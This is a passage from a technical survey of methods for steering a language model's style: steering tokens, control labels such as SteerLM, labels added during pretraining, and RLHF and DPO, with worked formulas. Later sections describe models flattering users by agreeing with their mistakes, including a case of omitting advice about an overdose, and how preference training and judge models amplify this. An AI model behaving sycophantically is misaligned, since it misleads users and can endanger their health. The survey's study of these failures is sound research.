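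The results for three requirements at once with Qwen3-8B were:

| Method | All three from the training set | At least one held out |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens with the composition token | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Both together | 87.9% | 62.9% |
| Steering tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Steering tokens side by side | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Merged LoRA additions | 58.4% | 17.6% |
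| LM-Steer | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Activation steering | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The composition token clearly does something that the word "and" doesn't. Its advantage over written instructions is less general. On sets of three with a held-out requirement, tokens beat instructions by 6.6 points in Qwen3-14B but lost by 0.7 points in Llama3-8B, 2.3 in Gemma3-4B and 2.5 in OLMo-7B. (The example answers came from a Qwen model, which may have helped the Qwen family.)

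Using tokens and instructions together gave the more robust gain, beating instructions alone in every model on these sets, and by 12.7 points in Llama3-8B. But no baseline repeats the instructions in words, so some of this gain could come from stating each requirement twice.

The method also has trouble when there are more requirements to meet. Radevski and colleagues trained another token for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and added it as a fourth requirement in tests with Qwen3-14B. Steering tokens met all four requirements 53.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for written instructions and 67.5% for the two together. With tokens alone, the success rates for the best and worst orders of the same four requirements differed by an average of 60 percentage points. A deployer would have to find a good order by trial and error or keep the written instructions as well.

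The near-zero scores for activation steering and LM-Steer are weak evidence of how well either method would control tone. Both produced broken text in this experiment, with average quality ratings between 1.1 and 1.3 out of 5. Radevski and colleagues note that LM-Steer suits soft preferences such as positive sentiment, not exact word counts.

Answers produced with steering tokens and answers produced with written instructions both scored 4.9 out of 5 from a language model that rated correctness and coherence together. This suggests the tokens don't damage the content, but the model rated only answers that had met every requirement, and a combined rating could miss small losses of accuracy.

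### From word counts to tone

A program can check all of these behaviours, but judging warmth or deference would need human raters or a language model, so Radevski and colleagues left tone for future work. The same training should work for tone, since the teacher can follow "be warm and patient" as readily as "answer in French". Combining styles may be harder. Writing in French rarely conflicts with a 50-word limit, but reassurance takes words, so it is harder for an answer to be both warm and brief. The closest case in the experiments is German with title case, because German already capitalises all its nouns.

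The best evidence on using a single token to control style comes from Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*. They train one vector for a frozen model to replace a system prompt of up to 3,000 tokens. As with steering tokens, the loss trains the vector to reproduce the model's probabilities under the full prompt, here on answers the model generates itself. A second loss term trains the vector so that the model can reconstruct the prompt's text from it.

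One test, RoleLLM, uses 95 characters, each with a long system prompt that describes a persona and a way of speaking. GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers from GPT-4. Qwen3-4B's win rate was 38.8% without a system prompt, 94.5% with the full prompt and 92.9% with the single token.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.4% with no prompt, 69.3% with the full prompt and 66.2% with the learned token. Dong, Jia and colleagues report the token's result as 95% of full-prompt performance, which is generous because it includes what the model scored with no prompt. The full prompt added 8.9 points and the token added 5.8, about two thirds as much.

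The training method seems to matter more than the number of vectors. On the same Llama model, a one-vector soft prompt trained on reference answers scored 46.7%, worse than no system prompt, and soft prompts of four and sixteen vectors scored even lower. A token trained only to reconstruct the prompt scored 21.4%. One vector is probably enough because it is trained to copy the model's own behaviour under the prompt.

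Unlike the word counts, these results are about style, but GPT-4o's preferences also reflect the content of an answer and how well it fits the character. The test and training questions came from the same dataset, so the experiment does not show whether a patient manner learned on one subject would carry over to another. *DIAL* (2026) also covers persona instructions, such as "Be humorous", and lets the user set their strength, but it uses an adapter of 20.6 million parameters instead of a single token.

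### Changing one position instead of adding one

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, change the model's activations at a single existing token. Their method, Prefix Steering, reuses the directions of ordinary activation steering. Unlike prefix-tuning, it adds no positions to the context and trains no new vectors. To get a direction for politeness, they average the activations for 100 polite sentences and subtract the average for 100 impolite ones. Prefix Steering adds this direction only at the last token of the prompt, or over five positions starting there, whereas activation steering often adds it at every token the model generates.

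The attention formula suggests why this might work. Suppose a developer appends one prompt token $p$ after the user's last token $t$. For a given query, let $a_t$ and $a_p$ be their exponentiated scores, which set their shares of attention, and $v_t$ and $v_p$ their values. A changed version of $t$ can stand in for both tokens if

$$a'_t = a_t + a_p, \qquad v'_t = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

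For example, let $a_t = 2$ and $a_p = 1$, and let one coordinate of the values be 0.3 for $t$ and 1.5 for $p$. Together the two tokens add 3 to the denominator of the attention output and $2 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 1.5 = 2.1$ to the numerator. A single token with a weight of 3 and a value of 0.7 adds the same amounts.

A single change to the activation must produce both the right weight and the right value. Zhu and Zhu first choose the part of the change that gives the right value. They then add a second part in a direction that the value matrix maps to zero, so it changes the weight but not the value. They prove that an exact match exists whenever there is such a direction that also affects the score for the current query.

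This result covers one attention head in one layer, with everything else held fixed, so it does not show that changing one token can reproduce the effect of a system prompt on a whole model. A change that works for one query may fail for the next, though Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most proportional to the new query's distance from a set of queries for which the match holds. Matching is harder with several heads because the same change has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a case where each of two heads has its own solution but no single change works for both. They also find that longer prompts tend to be harder to match in OLMo 3 7B.

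Zhu and Zhu don't use this construction to get the directions in their experiments. They report that averaged directions for safety partly align with constructed ones, so the theorem motivates the method more than it explains the results.

Zhu and Zhu tested Prefix Steering on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, giving the final answer to a maths problem in a box, and giving it in plain text. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour. For the first three tasks, they measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For the two formatting tasks, they used accuracy on the maths problems.

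Steering only one or five positions often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and generally preserved more capability. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five positions gave stronger control than steering one but usually preserved less capability. The effect could also last long after the steered positions. In the formatting tasks, steering at the start still influenced how the model presented its answer after working through the problem. This influence may persist through the altered activations or through the text the model has already written, and the experiments don't separate the two.

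Zhu and Zhu used 50 tuning examples to choose the layer and steering strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. This method could still select a setting that loses up to a fifth of the model's accuracy, which would be a large loss to accept for a more polite medical assistant.

Politeness is the task closest to interaction style, and the case for steering it rather than using a written prompt is weak. Prompting performed well on politeness, sentiment and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models may tend to box mathematical answers by default, which would make a request for plain text less effective. Steering might likewise be more useful for a style that goes against a model's defaults, such as bluntness in a model that strongly tends to reassure users, but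 they did not test one. The politeness prompt was just "Respond politely and respectfully", and the test covered single answers of up to 512 tokens, not whole conversations.

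## Control tokens built in during training

Prefixes and steering tokens work with whatever a frozen model has already learned. Control tokens get their meaning from conditional training, in which the developer trains the weights to predict each text given a label for its attributes. For a message $x$, an answer $y$ and a label $a$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, a, y_{<t})$$

which is the supervised fine-tuning loss with the label added to the context.

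A model learns to follow the label because doing so improves its predictions, even though the formula has no term for obeying it. Suppose half the answers to a certain kind of question are short and half are long, and nothing in the message indicates which to expect. Without a label, the model can do no better than give each a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A reliable label reduces that loss almost to zero, so training pushes the model to use it.

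But the model learns nothing from the label when it can already predict the style from the message. If every question about medicines in the training data had a warm answer, the model could predict the warmth from the question alone. It would never have seen the label "curt" with such a question, and might ignore it there.

### Early control codes

Researchers used this method well before chat assistants became common. *CTRL* (2019) describes a language model trained on raw text with a control code at the front of each sequence. The model had 1.6 billion weights and around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used it as a baseline. The codes came from structure already in the data, such as a text's source website, so nobody had to rate the texts. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces the "Opinion" code to a Reddit debating forum and the "Thought"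 code to another, r/showerthoughts.

A code like this selects everything that texts from its source have in common, including subjects and prejudices as well as tone. It also covers only what the developers labelled. *Plug and Play Language Models* compared methods on seven topics and found a matching CTRL code for all of them except military and space.

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) came closer to controlling interaction style. It used conditional training on a small-talk model to control how often the model asked questions, how specific its replies were, how much it repeated itself and how closely its replies related to what the other person had said. It also tested weighted decoding, which adjusts the scores of candidate words during generation without changing the model's weights. People held conversations of several turns with the models and rated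 them. Controlling combinations of these attributes clearly improved the ratings.

### SteerLM, step by step

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, applied conditional training to general assistants. The method begins with an attribute predictor, a language model that reads a message and an answer and writes out scores for the answer. The researchers, who work at Nvidia, trained it on 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset in which people had rated each response. They kept seven of the thirteen attributes and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. One of their sample labels is:

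`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

This describes an answer that is as funny as the scale allows but only moderately good.

The predictor then labels other data automatically, including 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset without such scores. Dong, Wang and colleagues also expected automatic labelling to even out the differences between strict and lenient raters.

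The next step is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, which uses the loss above with the label string as $a$. Poor answers can stay in the training data because their labels mark them as poor. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would train the model to imitate a rude answer, but here the model learns to associate it with a high toxicity score, which the deployer can then avoid requesting.

In an optional last step, the model generates new answers from labels that request the top quality score. The predictor scores these answers, and the model trains on them with the scores they received, not the scores requested. For example, an answer generated for a humour score of 9 might be labelled 3 in the training data if its joke isn't funny.

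The deployer writes the label string when the model is in use. Dong, Wang and colleagues tested their models with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and all other attributes set to 0, but a comedy app could raise the humour value without retraining.

Open Assistant's attributes had little to do with how an answer is written, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected 37,120 answers rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained Llama 2 70B on Open Assistant conversations labelled with these attributes and some of the original ones, and left out the last step because it had helped little.

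The demonstration includes measurements for two of the labels. Turning up verbosity raised the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1 in the American school system. The verbosity label is clearly useful, but most readers would find it hard to notice a change of 0.6 grades.

The grade formula may miss part of the effect, though, because it measures only the length of words and sentences. In the paper's example, the label changed the content of the answer as well as the wording. The low-complexity answer describes gravity as a force that pulls things together, and the high-complexity one adds that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime.

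### Training toward a target distribution

Nothing in SteerLM's fine-tuning checks that the answers a model generates actually match the requested label. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, address this with SteerLM 2.0, which first defines how often a model should give each answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model gives answer $y$, and $P(a \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the attribute predictor assigns that answer the label $a$.

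Suppose an ordinary model gives a long answer with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2. The predictor would label the long answer "brief" with probability 0.1 and the short one with probability 0.7. When the deployer asks for "brief", the calculation is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$$

Dividing each by their sum, 0.22, gives 0.36 for the long answer and 0.64 for the short one. The request more than triples the chance of a short answer, but a model that matches the target perfectly still gives the long one over a third of the time. Vague labels weaken control in this way even when training works as intended. A sharper predictor, which labelled the long answer "brief" with probability 0.01 and the short one with probability 0.95, would raise the chance of a short answer to 96%.

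The predictor in HelpSteer2 returns a single number for each attribute, so Wang and colleagues convert that number into probabilities for each level, using a spread that matches their training data. The standard deviation is 0.4 points for a score in the middle of the 0 to 4 scale.

To train toward the target, they sample ten answers to each prompt from a model that has already been through ordinary SteerLM training. Each answer gets a weight, which is its score under the target divided by its probability under the sampling model:

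$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\, P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

They scale the weights to add up to one, giving $w'_i$, and compare them with the shares $b'_i$ that the model in training currently gives the same answers. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\sum_i (w'_i - b'_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)$$

so training raises the probability of answers that have less than their share and lowers the others. In the example, suppose the sampling model gives the long and short answers equally often and produces one of each. Their weights are $0.08/0.5 = 0.16$ and $0.14/0.5 = 0.28$, which scale to 0.36 and 0.64. The model starts with shares of 0.5 each, so training pushes the short answer up with a strength of 0.14 and the long one down by the same amount.

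Wang and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 70B. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, supervised fine-tuning scored 7.96, the original SteerLM 8.17 and SteerLM 2.0 8.28. Their best DPO model scored 8.09. On AlpacaEval, another test of helpfulness, SteerLM 2.0 scored 29.9, below supervised fine-tuning at 32.9. These scores measure quality at one setting, and the researchers used a single combination of labels in the SteerLM 2.0 training stage, so the results don't show whether the new method makes a model follow other combinations more closely.

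*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a less successful attempt with the original method. Its SteerLM model, trained on a dialogue task, drifted far from the fine-tuned model it started from and reached a very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. A model trained on written feedback from GPT-3.5 stayed close to its starting point. The paper's SteerLM implementation differed from Nvidia's in both labelling and training, so the failure may not apply to SteerLM in general.

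### Noisy labels and linked attributes

People agree less about style than about quality. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between HelpSteer2's raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was initially 0.47 for helpfulness, 0.34 for verbosity and 0.29 for complexity. After they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and excluded about half of all annotations, agreement rose to 0.79 for helpfulness, but only to 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. HelpSteer2 doesn't include ratings of warmth or deference, but raters would probably find them at least as hard to score as verbosity.

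A program can supply cleaner labels when a formula defines the attribute. *Taming CATS* (2026) fine-tunes models to simplify text to a requested reading level or length. It computes each label from the reference simplification, to one decimal place, and puts it at the start of the model's answer. This avoids disagreement between raters, but a formula can measure the attribute poorly. For example, splitting sentences improves a readability score even if the text remains hard to understand.

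Correlated attributes are also harder to control separately. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so few answers score high on one and low on the other. A model trained on those labels therefore has few examples of how to change one without the other.

Verbosity and helpfulness are less tightly linked, with a correlation of 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. If a developer trained a model on HelpSteer with only verbosity labelled, asking it for a short answer would also tend to produce a slightly less helpful one. Labelling both attributes lets the model separate them, provided the data has enough answers that are both short and helpful.

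Wang and colleagues also retrained the HelpSteer model, leaving out one attribute at a time. Removing the verbosity labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.1% to 52.2%, although length has no obvious connection with truth. Removing the correctness labels lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.7% and raised the reading level of the answers from 8.7 to 9.0. Wang and colleagues report only one score for each setting, so some of these differences may be chance, but they suggest that developers can't assume each label affects only one trait.

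The numbers on the scale don't have a fixed meaning either. Wang and colleagues normally set verbosity to 4 with HelpSteer but lowered it to 2 with HelpSteer2. The average answer in the HelpSteer2 data was three times as long (1,493 characters compared with 497), but the average verbosity rating was less than half a point higher. A deployer who moves to a newly trained model has to check again what each value does.

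### Labels the model has never seen

SteerLM's seven attributes, with ten levels each, allow ten million label strings. Its two main datasets contain about 400,000 conversations in total, so most combinations cannot have come up in training, though a deployer can still write any of them. The model may still follow unseen combinations, since the string names each attribute separately and the model can learn about them one at a time, but the training loss does not measure this. Dong, Wang and colleagues used only combinations from the training data when they generated new answers for the last step.

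A smaller set of labels makes it possible to cover every combination. In *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice*, Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026) use six levels of language difficulty, two levels of emotional intensity and three emotional polarities (negative, neutral and positive), for a total of 36 combinations. They wrote open-ended questions meant to draw out answers across the whole range, and fine-tuned a model on generated answers that classifiers and language rules had labelled. They report that this improved the model's compliance with the requested values.

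Written rules then set the values at each turn of the practice interview. For example, if the user's recent messages have reached intermediate level but not advanced, the interviewer's next reply in the second phase should be at A2, an elementary level. A developer can read and correct such a rule more easily than a style that a model has learned from examples.

Values outside the training range are riskier. If the scale runs from 0 to 9, the training data has no examples of "verbosity:15". The model might produce an even longer answer than at 9, treat the number as a 1 or a 5, or ignore it.

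Shi, Cai and Yang (2024), in *LiFi*, represent strength in a way that limits this problem. They argue that ordinary labels are too coarse, because "the best movie I have ever seen" and "a good choice to kill your time" both count as positive. LiFi's labels are continuous scores from a classifier, and a text can score on several attributes at once. Each attribute $k$ has its own set of adapters in a frozen GPT-2, and the scores $c_k$ determine how much each set contributes:

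$$w_k = \frac{\exp(c_k/T)}{\sum_i \exp(c_i/T)}$$

where $T$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the weights differ. When the model is in use, the deployer sets the score of the wanted attribute to a positive value $\alpha$ and the rest to zero. With two attributes and $T = 1$, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the wanted adapters 73% of the weight, and an $\alpha$ of 3 gives them 95%. Because the weight can't exceed 100%, an extreme value has a bounded effect.

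In a test with neutral prompts, a classifier judged 99.2% of LiFi's continuations positive, compared with 95.4% for Fudge, which re-ranks candidate words as the model writes. But LiFi's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 64.9 compared with Fudge's 45.7. Positive sentiment is also a cruder target than, say, reassurance that stays honest about a risk.

### Labels throughout pretraining

SteerLM teaches labels to a model that has already been trained on most of its data without them. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, instead supply labels throughout pretraining. They argue that an ordinary model has to infer what kind of writing comes next, so its prediction for the next word is an average over the possible kinds, weighted by how likely each one seems from the text so far.

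Suppose a kind word has probability 0.6 in warm writing and 0.1 in curt writing. If the model assigns a 90% chance that the conversation is warm, the kind word's probability is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. A few hostile messages might lower that chance to 30%, and the kind word's probability to 0.25. Supplying "warm" as a separate input means the model doesn't have to infer the style from the text, so the probability stays at 0.6 in this simplified example. The text can still affect the model in other ways.

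The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can describe. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B. They filtered out features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, grouped similar ones, and ended up with 844 units, each with a written description. Having this many labels lets a developer choose which traits to control after pretraining, instead of being limited to a handful chosen beforehand.

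During pretraining, the researchers divide documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and record which units are active in each one. A separate encoder receives some of the active and inactive units as labels, and the language model attends to the encoder's output while predicting the segment. Information flows only from the encoder to the language model, so the text cannot directly alter the encoder's output. The researchers also splice together segments from different documents, which makes the labels more useful because the earlier text is less predictive of what comes next. A second, smaller loss trains the model to predict the next segment's units.

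In use, the model predicts labels for its own next segment, and the deployer shifts these labels toward the wanted concept using either contrasting examples or a one-sentence description. Matching the sentence to the units' descriptions gave a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with the labels derived from examples, so the descriptions are evidently a weak guide to what the units do. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41 on new concepts.

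The fairest test compares a model with built-in labels and 412 million weights to a control with 399 million, trained on the same data with the same recipe. The control is decoder-only, the usual design, which has no separate encoder. Another language model rated how strongly each requested concept appeared in the answers on a scale from 0 to 2. Castillo and colleagues found that the labelled model could be steered far more strongly, or more fluently, than the control. They then attacked both models by adding text or learned vectors to the user's message to make the concept disappear. After the attacks, the labelled model still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the control scored at most 0.83, even with the steering method that held up best.

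The comparisons at 3 billion weights are less tightly controlled, but they include a version of Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on the same steered conversations with SteerLM-style labels. Another version received the request as a written instruction. The figures below give the share of the original concept score that remained after two kinds of attack.

| Method | Adversarial text | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
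| Labels from pretraining | 92% | 81% |
| Written instruction, learned in fine-tuning | 85% | 33–42% |
| SteerLM-style labels, learned in fine-tuning | 73% | 33–42% |

Before any attack, written instructions steered Pythia more strongly than labels built in during pretraining did, and SteerLM-style labels steered it less strongly. Pretraining with labels therefore improves robustness to attack more than steering strength. That could matter for an assistant that has to stay patient with an abusive user, although the experiments used optimised attacks and concepts from AxBench, many of which are topics rather than ways of interacting.

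The model also scored lower than fine-tuned Pythia on most tests of general ability, including 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to making nearly ten passes over a small dataset. They repeated the data partly because labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining. An attacker who can write directly to the model's internal activations can still remove much of the steering.

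### Labels and settings in released models

Some released models have public documentation for their control tokens. Microsoft Azure's *Nemotron 3 8B Chat 4k SteerLM* gives the full prompt format for one of Nvidia's older models. A string of 18 attributes goes immediately before each of the assistant's answers, so a deployer can change the style from one turn to the next. In the sample string, quality, complexity and verbosity are set to 4, and humour and creativity are set to 0. The string also has entries for political content, moral judgement and the language of the answer.

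It is harder to tell how a setting in a commercial product works. ChatGPT's menu options for warmth and enthusiasm, for example, could insert a trained label, add a sentence to the system prompt or switch to different weights. So could a setting for verbosity, persona or reasoning effort (how much a model works through before it answers). These settings are documented, but any claim that they use control tokens is a guess unless the developer publishes the prompt format or the training method. The method matters because a developer can reword a system prompt in a minute but has to train the model again to remove a trained label's side effects.

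## Preference fine-tuning for style

Supervised fine-tuning and control tokens both depend on example answers in the wanted style. Preference fine-tuning needs only comparisons between answers, which are often easier to make than a good answer is to write. For example, most people could choose between two replies to someone frightened about their liver, even though few could write the right reply themselves.

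### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarises the usual RLHF procedure, which starts with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning. The developer samples two answers to each message, and a rater picks one. $y_w$ denotes the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a message $x$ and an answer $y$ and gives the answer a single score, $r(x, y)$. A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

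$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training lowers $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the raters' actual choices, and so makes those choices more probable.

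In the last stage, the developer trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to write answers that score well without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes moving away from that copy more heavily. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those the raters saw. Without it, the language model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well, or to write the same high-scoring answer every time.

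### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a long training run in which the language model keeps writing new answers. DPO avoids both by solving the objective on paper. For any message, the distribution that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, and the KL term is best when it is zero, which happens only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

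Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can also run backwards, from the best model to the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same message, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Write $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for an answer's log-probability ratio under the model in training. Using this model in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues:

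$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

The developer only has to compute the probabilities of two existing answers under two models. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probability ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, the implied preference for the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.55$. Before training, both ratios were zero, so the preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

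An implied preference of 90% would need a gap of 22 between the two log ratios. Each log ratio is a sum over the answer's tokens, so with two answers of 200 tokens each, an average shift of 0.055 per token, up in one answer and down in the other, would be enough. A small change in word choice can therefore make the loss small if it runs through the whole answer, as tone usually does.

Each pair's influence on training depends on how wrong the model still is about it. The pair in the example gets a weight of $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$, and a pair at 90% gets a weight of 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though in the first case the model has become less likely to write the chosen answer.

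In the DPO paper's experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### Building pairs that differ only in style

The loss uses the probabilities of two whole answers but doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing one. Suppose a rater prefers "That's an easy mistake, and it's unlikely to harm you if you've had eight or fewer in 24 hours" to "Three tablets never hurt anyone. Stop fussing." The first answer is both kinder and more accurate. Training raises its probability and lowers that of the second, so the model learns about both tone and accuracy. If the kinder answer had contained the false claim, training would have pushed the model toward both the kinder tone and the false claim. A reward model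 has the same problem because it is fitted to the same choices.

Both answers in a preference pair should state the same facts, preferably in the same words, if the goal is to teach only tone. Whatever the answers share then largely cancels out, as in contrastive training of prefixes.

Such pairs are hard to make because a language model that rewrites an answer to be warmer will also introduce its own vocabulary and habits, and the rater or reward model may respond to those. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They first ask a model to strengthen one feature, then to rewrite the result without that feature. They compare the two rewritten versions and discard the original, so both carry the rewriting model's habits.

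Even then, other differences remain. In one of their sample pairs for length, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, while the long one recommends at least 30 minutes a day and says people "may experience" benefits. The long answer adds advice and a hedge, and a reader could reasonably prefer it for the advice.

A developer who wants warmth without flattery also needs a rule for labelling the preference pairs. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the answer shifts toward it, and that shift makes the answer less truthful, less complete or less likely to correct a mistake. Suppose a user has taken ten tablets and writes, "I feel fine, so it must be OK." A warm answer could say it's good that they feel fine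 and still tell them to ring a doctor. Without that advice, the answer would be sycophantic, even if every sentence in it were true. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it isn't clear how consistently raters would apply it.

### How agreement gets into the reward

Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for this tendency in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that SteerLM's developers also used. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Raters were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

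More recent measurements suggest a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. They then took how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives this difference in percentage points. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries.

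| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, but they also note that a model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn a general link between agreement and reward. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large, though, so the results depend heavily on the choice of dataset.

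Training can turn a weak preference into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this from the formula for $\pi^*$. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and the reward is 0.1 higher for agreeing than for correcting them, which means that raters prefer the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$, so the model then agrees 40% of the time. A model that never agreed with mistaken users before training would still never do so, because its odds of agreement start at zero.

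To see how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training can therefore either increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward.

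They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. In the 20% example, a penalty of 0.1 would exactly cancel the gap and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. This part of their work is theoretical, and the method needs a reliable way to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them.

Replacing human raters with language models is not a simple fix for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judge's instructions can also increase sycophancy. From 3,602 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small Llama model using grading criteria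 that emphasised them. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained using criteria that de-emphasised the same values. This effect is modest given that they deliberately chose the values they expected to be worst, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Length bias and its remedies

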